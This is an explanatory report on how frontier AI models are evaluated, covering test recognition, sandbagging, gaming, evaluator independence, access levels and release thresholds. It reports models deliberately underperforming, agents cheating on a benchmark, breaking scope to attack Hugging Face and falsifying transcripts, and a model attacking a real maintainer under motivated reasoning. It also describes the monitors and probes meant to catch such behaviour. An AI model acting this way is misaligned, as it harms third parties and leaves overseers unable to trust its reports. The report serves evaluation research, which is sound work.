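Mythos 5 had correctly recognised that it was in a test, but had wrongly described the maintainer as a simulated character. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this mistake explained the attack by replaying the situation in a simulation and adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With more of this information, the model agreed more often, when asked separately, that an attack would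 harm a real person, but it still attacked in every run. When an explicit instruction not to attack was added as well, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

The belief that the target was simulated therefore looks more like a justification than a cause. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and found that the model's clearly invalid arguments all favoured the conclusion that let it continue.

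They then tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 attempted to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four models did so in 1% of runs or fewer. Three of those four were Claude models newer than Mythos 5. Mythos 5 had raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and the newer Claude models raised it much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the newer models were better aligned or better at spotting the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right.

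The same experiment that may make the newest Claude models look too safe may make GPT-6 Astra look too dangerous. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that its tools had returned fabricated results, so it might have attacked less often if it had taken the targets to be real.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat misconduct as important evidence even when a model says that its surroundings are simulated. The July incident supports this advice, since Mythos 5 described a real person as simulated. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) described four other cases in which evaluators told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected it to the open internet.

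Whether the model identified the target as real hardly matters for a capability result, because a model that can sustain an attack on a person it identifies as simulated can also sustain one on a person it correctly identifies as real.

### Sandbagging on instruction, by training and unprompted

Most studies of sandbagging use models that researchers told or trained to underperform. Nguyen and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, 1,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It got 58.6% right under ordinary instructions and 15.6% when told to underperform. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so the model must have identified many of the right answers to avoid them. A score that far below chance would make an evaluator suspicious.

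A more skilful sandbagger would imitate a weaker model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether evaluators could catch one. A red team prepared two password-locked sandbaggers and, to mislead the investigators, three harmless models with odd habits such as overusing double negatives. A blue team then had 160 hours of staff time to identify the sandbaggers without retraining the models. It missed one sandbagger and accused all three harmless models, so it classified only one of the five correctly. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it got two right, still below the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

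Some experiments give a model a reason to underperform without instructing it to. In one, researchers told a model that its goal was to advance mathematics, and that its developers would not deploy it if it answered more than half the questions correctly. Its score fell, and the model wrote in its chain of thought that it needed to underperform.

Unprompted cases are much harder to establish. *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's system card, Mythos 5.2 quit without running an experiment in 63% of research tests. Quitting lowers a score, but the percentage doesn't show whether the model objected to the task, expected to fail or was hiding an ability. None of this evidence shows a frontier model hiding a dangerous capability from evaluators without prompting.

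### Gaming, and the OpenAI agents

Gaming is better documented than test recognition. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) found cheating in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks that take people eight hours or more. If a model appeared to succeed in 50 of 100 runs and 16% of those successes involved cheating, only 42 would be honest. Counting only those 42 could understate the model's capability, because it might have solved some of the other eight tasks honestly if it had not found a way to cheat.

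The largest known case began in July 2026, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to exploit one specified software flaw. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI investigating the case for METR and Redwood Research, and report their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had intended to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and cooperated on ways to cheat. About 700 joined an attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

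The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks, but they wrongly believed that the automated scorer would check how they got the answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack was meant more to find out how the scorer worked than to steal answers.

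A high score from such agents would have been weak evidence that they could exploit the specified flaws. But the incident supports the claim that a large group of these agents can coordinate a break-in at a real company, which ExploitGym was not designed to test. An evaluator who discarded the runs as cheating would lose this more important result.

The incident is also evidence about propensity. The instructions allowed agents to use only the specified flaw, and before joining the attack, agents wrote in their reasoning that it was out of scope and unethical. It is less clear how often agents would act this way elsewhere, because the impossible tasks strongly encouraged cheating and Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern.

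Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had falsified parts of the record in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they examined. The falsifications they found were small, obvious trials, but evaluators usually detect cheating by reading transcripts, and a subtler falsification could go unnoticed. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to search the transcripts, because there were far too many for people to read, and could not rule out that it had misled them about the agents, some of which were copies of itself.

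### The case for a simpler explanation

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, argue that researchers have read too much into such experiments. They work at AISI, which also ran several of the studies described above. They compare research on AI "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers relied on striking anecdotes and overlooked the cues they were giving the animals. When one of them, Herb Terrace, systematically analysed recordings of the chimpanzee Nim, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs.

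On sandbagging, they point to a well-known experiment in which researchers told models to answer questions on dangerous topics wrongly and compared them with models told to answer correctly. The result is what you would expect if models simply follow instructions. They also argue that being able to sort transcripts into tests and real conversations doesn't mean a model "knows" it is being tested, just as a program that can sort photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes doesn't know whether its own computer is indoors.

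Later work has not overturned the argument about sandbagging. Nguyen and colleagues instructed their model to underperform, and Taylor and colleagues trained theirs to. Both studies show that a model *can* sandbag, but neither shows that models tend to. This should still worry regulators, because a developer that wanted to avoid extra safeguards could instruct or train its model to underperform. The auditing game suggests that outside testers might not notice.

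The argument about recognition is weaker than it was in 2025. Models now produce unprompted text in the middle of tasks suggesting that the task may be a test, and Anthropic has linked internal signs of recognition to particular choices. Neither finding shows that a model has anything like human awareness, but an evaluator only needs to know whether recognition changes the result.

Instruction-following cannot fully explain the July incidents either. OpenAI's agents broke explicit rules, and Mythos 5 sometimes attacked after being told not to. A fairly mundane explanation may still be right, since all these agents seem to have been trying to complete their assigned tasks. In its later experiment, AISI also avoided relying on anecdotes by counting how often eight models did the same thing in 100 scenarios.

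### What evaluators do about it

One response is to make tests more realistic. Nguyen and colleagues used their probe on four sets of prompts for studying deception, and it classified between 37% and 100% of each set as test-like. AISI had to leave GPT-6 Astra out of its replay of the July incident because the model recognised the simulation so often. Real surroundings are more convincing than simulated ones, but when AISI used the real internet for realism in July, it put real people within reach of the agents. AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access and is introducing live monitoring. It also checks that its tasks have a legitimate solution, which should reduce the pressure to cheat as well.

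*Inspecting the model's reasoning and internal activity* has had mixed results. The chain of thought can reveal things that are hidden in the finished work. When AISI tested whether Claude models would continue sabotage begun earlier in a task, Mythos Preview's reasoning contradicted its account of its work in 65% of the cases where it continued, compared with 5% to 8% for two other models. This check fails if a model leaves its real reasons out of its chain of thought.

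Researchers can also alter a model's internal activity. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a study by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its activity so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. Nguyen and colleagues had less success with their sandbagging model. Adjustments based on their probes recovered less than 5% of the accuracy it had lost, and the best adjustment of another type recovered 25%. But an adjustment linked to Japanese emoticons recovered about 22%, so these gains may have had little to do with awareness. A short line in the prompt suggesting that the model was in real use recovered 83%. In the auditing game, probes flagged one sandbagger but also flagged harmless models with odd habits.

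*Further training* has worked best against sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues restored both sandbagging models to full performance by training them on a single correct answer to a question from the same test. Training them on other tasks or training them not to refuse did not work. Harmless models sometimes improved too, so a higher score after training doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging, though this matters little to an evaluator who only wants to know the most a model can do. The method still requires someone who can supply a correct answer. It might also work less well on a model that developed its own reasons to hold back than on one locked with a password.

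Evaluators can train a model to try harder on a capability test and still learn what the original model could do. Training can't fix propensity results in the same way, because training a model to behave differently changes the propensity the test was supposed to measure.

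## Who should run the evaluations, and with what access?

Further training works best against sandbagging, but an outside evaluator can train a closed model only if the developer agrees. The developer also decides who gets access to the model before release, for how long, and with which safeguards switched off. An independent evaluator may therefore be unable to check the developer's most important claims. The developer's own staff can check almost anything, but they have a stake in the result.

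### What independence is meant to add

The 2023 calls for independent testing were based mostly on the developer's conflict of interest. A company earns money by releasing a model, and its staff make many judgement calls during testing, such as how many tokens to allow and whether to count a doubtful run. Even if nobody lies, those choices can produce a result that favours release. An evaluator who gains nothing from the release has less reason to stop testing early.

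Outsiders can also bring different expertise. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argued that a developer's safety team may be too small and too uniform to represent everyone who uses its products. But choosing independent evaluators can also mean losing expertise. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* describes people who can test frontier capabilities in a scientifically valid way as the scarcest resource, and says this expertise has increasingly moved into private companies.

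The third benefit is *public credibility*, which depends on more than the absence of a contract. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors be free from commercial and political influence, as is standard in US financial auditing and European aviation certification. It also notes that many frontier AI experts hold shares in frontier AI companies. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics had attacked some outside evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that funds much work on AI risk.

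*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines independent evaluators as those who can choose their methods, interpret the results and publish them without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies their computers, data and model access. They must also be able to run the tests themselves, repeat them and continue the work from year to year. Under this demanding definition, a university team that designs an excellent test but runs it on computing credits donated by a developer would not count as independent, because the developer could stop the donations.

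### Four ways to organise testing

| | Who pays | Who chooses the tests | Who may publish | Who can act on the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer's own staff** | The developer | The developer | The developer, which may have legal duties to report | The developer |
| **Outside evaluators under an agreement** | The developer or donors | The evaluator, within an agreed scope | The evaluator, usually after the developer has requested redactions | The developer |
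| **Government institutes** | Taxpayers | The institute, usually within an agreement with the developer | The government | Usually the developer; in the EU, also the Commission |
| **Unaffiliated researchers** | Universities, donors or the researchers | The researchers | The researchers | The developer, if it chooses to |

An *outside evaluator under an agreement* could lose a large share of its future work by offending one developer, because there are only about five frontier developers. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 research organisations, has published a standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard's conflict-of-interest rules overlook recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard can't stop a developer from using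 future access as leverage. In one hypothetical example, a developer offers an evaluator a job at four times their salary during the evaluation.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) also objects that many of the forum's members share funders and personnel with one another and with the AI industry. A reader who distrusts the industry therefore has little reason to find these evaluators more credible than the companies, though none of this proves that anyone has altered a finding.

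*Government institutes* don't depend on developers for money, but they answer to politicians. *AP sources* (PBS News, 2026) reported in November that the White House had asked officials at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, to report informally to a White House office. The government also decides what the public learns. Days after the president signed Executive Order 14409 in June, the Trump administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026).

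An evaluator can have a legal right to test a model without having the power to block its release. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) commented on a proposed US framework that would require CAISI to evaluate every frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so the strength of the requirement would depend on CAISI's staffing. The institute added that, because there are so few frontier developers, government assessments could be quicker and more independent than those from a new industry of private assessors.

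Belonging to an official testing network doesn't guarantee independence either. Adan and colleagues examined three joint exercises by an international network of government institutes and found that the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. For a 2025 test of AI agents, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated data into Kiswahili, but there is no record that they ran any model. Adan and colleagues also studied 12 African evaluation projects and found that teams that controlled the design of a test but not the infrastructure were at most partly independent.

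*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body that would test advanced models before deployment. The idea came from an essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who modeled it on the self-regulatory body for American brokers. Such a body could pool scarce expertise, but its independence would depend on whether the companies could appoint its leaders or cut its budget.

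### What each level of access can support

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates three aspects of access: what the evaluator can do with the model, what the developer discloses about it, and how much time the evaluator has.

*The public interface* supports rule-in claims, which state that a model has a capability. An outsider who gets a working exploit from a chatbot has shown that the model can supply one and that its safeguards failed, but a refusal shows only that the safeguards held on that occasion. Request limits may prevent the evaluator from measuring a success rate precisely, and once the model is public, attackers have the same access.

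An evaluator can test a model's capability before release by using a version that hasn't been trained to refuse and has no content filters. If this version fails 60 times to break into a practice network, refusals don't explain the failures. The model's chain of thought can help show whether it was stuck or holding back. But the results still depend on the evaluator's prompts, so they support a claim that the model lacks the capability only for attackers who have skill and resources similar to the evaluator's and can't retrain the model.

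*Token probabilities* make some measurements much more precise. Suppose a model has a one-in-10,000 chance of giving a particular short answer. An evaluator who sees only the outputs would need about 30,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing that answer at least once, whereas one who sees the probabilities can calculate the chance directly. Token probabilities help less with a long cyberattack, which could succeed in countless ways.

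*Fine-tuning* access supports stronger rule-out claims, because the evaluator can try to train out any reluctance or deliberate underperformance, as in the auditing game described earlier. Evaluators also need it to test what attackers could do with downloadable weights or a fine-tuning service that the developer sells.

*Internal states* help with claims about why a model behaved as it did, such as whether it was lying. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested how much this access is worth compared with more queries and more computing power. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied what each auditor had:

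| Audit | What helped most |
|---|---|
| Estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups | More queries and more computing power |
| Detecting whether a developer had swapped in a model's response to a different input | Access to the model's internal layers |
| Detecting lies by four open language models | Access to a first internal layer; further layers added little |

Goyal and colleagues conclude that a company unwilling to expose a model's internals could sometimes offer more queries or computing power instead. Charnock and colleagues argue that one kind of access generally can't replace another, since a hidden trigger that is easy to find by examining the model's internals may be nearly impossible to find through queries. The two positions are partly compatible, because more queries improve an estimate of how often something happens, but even millions of tests can miss a rare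 failure. Goyal and colleagues didn't study dangerous capabilities, and two of their three audits used small classifiers, so a regulator can't use their results to work out how many extra queries would make up for a lack of access to the weights.

*Training information* helps an evaluator judge whether a high score came from memorised answers and whether the developer removed dangerous material from the training data. Goyal and colleagues cite another auditing game in which a team with access to a model's weights and training data uncovered the model's hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. The successful team had both kinds of access, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

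The developer's own test results are useful too, but how useful depends on what the developer shares. OpenAI once gave METR only an assurance that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings. Transcripts would have let METR check whether OpenAI's tests were any good.

*Time* limits how useful any other access can be. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones, so they tend to find only obvious problems. But a long evaluation causes delay, and the developer may keep changing the model in the meantime and release a version that differs from the one tested.

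### The January 2026 proposal

Charnock and colleagues combine these kinds of access into three levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AL1** | Outputs and chain of thought, with safeguards on or off | Topics in the training data, details of safeguards, assurances about internal tests | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
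| **AL2** | AL1 plus fine-tuning and token probabilities | Also the methods behind the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
| **AL3** | AL2 plus full access to internal activity | Also full internal reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | Releases that depend on the results |

The EU Code requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues match their three access levels to standards in the Code: AL1 to "best practice", AL2 to "the state of the art" and AL3 to "more innovative" methods. They consider AL1 the minimum for frontier models and AL2 "clearly within reach" for the companies. The matching is their own reading of the Code, which gives 20 business days only as an example, and they had to infer current practice from public documents.

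Each level of access brings security risks. Token probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, and an evaluator with a version that never refuses could misuse it or let it leak. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers, giving evaluators temporary accounts and logging what they do. If a model can help with biological weapons, its developer still has good reason to vet the people who get the version without safeguards.

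### Too little access, and flaws that outsiders found

Evaluators have often had less access than AL1. According to Charnock and colleagues, the UK's AISI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. METR needs more time than that to measure a time horizon. Apollo Research was concerned that the model's low rate of deception might reflect awareness of being tested, which is hard to determine in a few days.

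The outside investigation of the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face was also constrained. Goyal and colleagues report that the three investigators were limited to seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact any non-public information. The investigators could reconstruct much of the attack from transcripts, but without access to the model they couldn't test how readily it would do the same again.

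Outsiders have nevertheless found flaws that developers missed, and Longpre and colleagues list many in released products. Some researchers got past safeguards by writing requests in languages with little training data. Others used companies' own fine-tuning services to remove a model's safety training without being detected. These findings mostly concern safeguards, which outsiders can test through a public interface.

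Outside testers' findings from before a release are harder to learn about, because a developer can fix a problem before the public hears of it. OpenAI and Anthropic have given the UK and US government institutes unusually detailed information, including several versions of their filters, the filters' scores and lists of known weaknesses. This lets testers look for new flaws instead of rediscovering old ones.

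### From the 2024 proposals to evaluators inside the companies

In 2024, Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that an auditor who can only query a model can't audit it rigorously. Two years later, Charnock and colleagues, including Casper, still knew of no outside evaluator who had tried full access to a closed model's internals. That began to change in November 2026, when OpenAI agreed to let researchers from the company Goodfire analyse its models' internals.

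Longpre and colleagues addressed a different problem in 2024. Leading companies' terms of service banned tests for most sensitive flaws, and some researchers had lost their accounts without warning while working in good faith. Others avoided the most dangerous subjects. The paper proposed two protections:

- a *legal safe harbour*, in which companies promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers who follow agreed rules for disclosing flaws
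- a *technical safe harbour*, which protects researchers' accounts from suspension

Companies could let universities or nonprofits decide who qualifies as a researcher, to keep attackers from posing as one, or they could give suspended researchers a proper appeal. Companies have made their most ambitious offers of access to evaluators they select themselves. Adan and colleagues still say that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats.

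In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's, Sam Altman, said they would welcome outside evaluators embedded in their companies with employee-level access, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). More than 100 people, including AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, then signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories wanted embedded evaluators to have editorial control, direct contact with the company's board, protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that would continue after an unflattering report. They also wanted broader access for other independent researchers.

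Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a model's final version come too late, because some of the worst risks arise while the company is training the model or using it internally. The Hugging Face attack supports this, since most of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased model. Apollo Research has an interest in the conclusion because it now does this kind of work.

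On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert oversight. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

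Mowshowitz (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026) welcomes the agreements but says they don't amount to employee-level access. NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman's promise. For example, under one of Apollo Research's terms, if an OpenAI engineer tells the team that colleagues skipped a test, Apollo Research can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team establishes it by other means. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo Research may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

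Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work looks more like a contract to help OpenAI than an independent assessment. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, though Goodfire reportedly declined.

The four agreements deal mainly with alignment, safeguards and monitoring. They may produce good evidence about what a model tends to do, but they aren't designed to establish that it lacks a dangerous capability, such as the ability to help make a biological weapon.

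### The dispute over secrecy

There are three good reasons to keep some results secret. The first is that they can contain hazardous details. A transcript in which a model correctly explains how to grow a pathogen is dangerous no matter who publishes it, and a list of a filter's weaknesses helps attackers until the developer fixes them.

Trade secrets are the second reason. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (October 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, although Amodei had said evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control". The companies feared that evaluators would take proprietary information to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

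A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that companies' most valuable secrets can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. If a new training method made a model deceptive, for example, an evaluator could hardly explain the problem without describing the method. The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's letter accept redactions to protect intellectual property, but want a time limit on the process. Under Apollo Research's agreement, OpenAI can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

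The third reason is that leaked tests can contaminate later models' training data. Hickok (2026) acknowledges in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that keeping the cyber benchmark under Executive Order 14409 classified also keeps adversaries from working out which attacks the US government can detect.

Hickok nevertheless objects to how much the order leaves secret. The order doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress, and it gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies. Researchers can't find out where the threshold is or whether officials apply it consistently. Even a developer might not learn how its model scored if its staff lack security clearance.

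De Mooy proposes a compromise based on export controls. For decades, the US government published the encryption key lengths above which its rules applied, while keeping its assessment methods classified. It could likewise publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review, the standard of evidence, and yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided.

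Anyone can read a key length from a product's specification, but finding out whether a model can exploit a new software flaw requires a test. A published threshold would therefore give developers less certainty than the encryption rules did. But none of the three reasons for secrecy justifies hiding how many models the government reviewed or what it decided.

### One agency that sets the standard and applies it

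In October 2026, the Federation of American Scientists criticised the NSA director's dual role in helping to set the classified benchmark and then applying it. If the benchmark is faulty, no expert outside the process could notice. The Federation somewhat overstates the point, since the Treasury and the cybersecurity agency CISA also help develop the benchmark. But the director makes the final decision, and no outsider checks either the benchmark or its use.

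The Federation proposes using federally funded research and development centres as third-party assessors. These centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, do research for the government under long-term agreements. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* counts 42 of them, sponsored by 12 agencies. The Department of Defense would designate suitable centres, and federal agencies would still make the final decision.

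These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, which would limit the extra cost. Their agreements also restrict outside work, so they wouldn't depend on money from the developers whose models they assess. But they would depend on the government. The Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessors, and several of the suggested centres already work with the agencies that designed the benchmark. They could catch technical errors but would have reasons not to embarrass a sponsor.

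The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for "trusted partners", the organisations that get early access to powerful models. De Mooy writes that about 100 organisations had such access by August, although the government had not published how it chose them. Publishing the criteria would let a hospital or power company that had been turned down see why, without revealing the classified tasks or any developer's trade secrets.

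## Can evaluation results justify a decision to release a model?

The developer nearly always decides whether to release a model, even when someone else runs the tests. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a policy on how they make this decision. All three policies rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of capability at which the company says it will add safeguards or stop.

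### Thresholds, early warnings and margins

A threshold usually describes a real-world danger, such as a model that gives substantial help to someone with a basic scientific education who wants to make a biological weapon. The companies test for this danger with proxies that a model should pass some time before it reaches the threshold. They treat a pass as an early warning, and the gap between that warning and the threshold is the safety margin.

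Safety margins have proved hard to measure. Under Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, tests were supposed to give warning at least about a sixfold increase in effective training computation before a model became dangerous. In the October 2024 entry of its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer, and that its techniques could not predict a buffer with confidence. It had relied on "empirical observations and rough predictions". Some tests had also lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step. Anthropic thought the resulting risk was minimal, which was probably true of its 2024 models, but the company could not measure the buffer as precisely as the sixfold figure implied.

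OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two capability levels. *High* capability could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm", and *Critical* capability could open unprecedented ones. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model with High capability until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. The thresholds cover biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to Critical capability.

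Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Under the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, reaching an alert threshold triggers a response plan, and reaching the critical level itself requires a safety case, a structured argument that release is safe enough. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for one cyber capability. Google concluded that the model had not reached the critical level, and the alert did not stop the release.

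The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force in May 2025 states the common logic most plainly. It allowed Anthropic to deploy a model if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, or if they had passed a threshold and the required safeguards were in place. A developer can therefore argue either that the model can't do the dangerous thing or that safeguards prevent users from getting it to do so.

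### Claude Opus 4, from a trial to a decision

In May 2025 Anthropic moved from the first argument to the second. In one of its tests of Claude Opus 4, people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, some with the model's help and some with only the internet. The internet group scored 25% on average and the Opus 4 group scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic had used threat modelling to set the acceptable limit at 2.8 times, and had judged that five times or more would bring serious additional risk.

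The model appeared to pass, but each group had only about ten people, and each average had a margin of about 13 percentage points. At the extremes of both margins, the true ratio could be as low as 1.3, which would be harmless, or as high as 6.3, which is well above the danger threshold. The trial was also one of several biology tests, and the model had improved on others.

Anthropic announced on 22 May that it had not determined whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. It had clearly ruled this out for every earlier model but could not do so for Opus 4, so it released the model under stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Plans it had published in October 2024 describe four layers of protection against misuse: vetting customers who need looser limits, screening requests and answers in real time with classifiers (automatic filters), monitoring past conversations more slowly,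 and making quick fixes when someone finds a way around the filters. Other measures protect the weights from theft. The policy called for a follow-up assessment to confirm that the model did not need even stronger protections.

This was a sensible use of weak evidence, because a false alarm would cost Anthropic some money and annoy some biologists, whereas a missed danger could kill people. It went smoothly because the safeguards were nearly ready. If they had been a year away, Anthropic would have had to delay the release by a year or examine whether a result of 2.5, with ten people per group, was strong enough evidence to justify the delay.

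The second argument also needs checking after release. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the company's latest risk assessment, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed, and revised one of its chemical and biological risk ratings for the worse. Part of the case for release relied on those classifiers during the gap.

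### What Anthropic has changed since

The difficulty arose first in biology and then in AI research. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research. In the log entry recording this decision, it wrote that confidently ruling the threshold out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

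Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original had committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) centres on two kinds of public document: Risk Reports, which estimate the combined risk from all the company's deployed models, and Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out its safety goals. A separate part makes recommendations for the whole industry.

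The policy advocate Nathan Calvin objects that the new version abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company can't give enough assurance about risk. Mowshowitz (2026) relays this criticism in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, along with a reply from Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who defends the change as necessary for flexibility. In April Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, but so is any company. The promise mattered because it would have bound Anthropic when pausing would have hurt the company. But a company that can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold can't meaningfully keep a promise tied to it, and the February log entry suggests that Anthropic was close to that position.

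Later versions restored some outside pressure. Since 29 April, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's board, has been able to request external reviews of Risk Reports, and it can approve or reject the reviewers.

### OpenAI's Astra models

OpenAI faced the same problem with a more dangerous capability. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. Under its framework, the question became how to keep training and testing the model safely.

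OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response. The company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, kept its largest planned training run on hold, and moved work on Astra into more isolated computing environments. Automatic monitors now watch Astra whenever it uses tools. If they flag a likely breach of a critical boundary and staff can't show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, staff are expected to stop the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computation as the activity being monitored. It is hard to say how much of this response the cyber tests caused, since OpenAI was also responding to its agents' attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI also wrote that it needed to go beyond the existing framework.

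A different kind of test stopped a release the following month. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. These are propensities, which no capability threshold would have detected. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

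### The argument from inability

A developer that releases a model without special safeguards is making an argument of this form:

1. The tests cover the ways in which the model could cause the harm.
2. The testers got as much out of the model as its users could.
3. The model did not deliberately underperform.
4. A model below the threshold poses little risk.
5. Nothing that happens after release changes any of this.

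Therefore, release is safe.

The first premise rests on threat models, which are accounts of how someone could do the harm. It fails when the harm happens in a way that no threat model describes. In May 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern", so the earlier wording had not quite matched that threat model. OpenAI says it is still developing threat models and tests for areas including sandbagging, autonomous replication and nuclear risks. The coordinated attack on Hugging Face was also outside what ExploitGym was designed to test.

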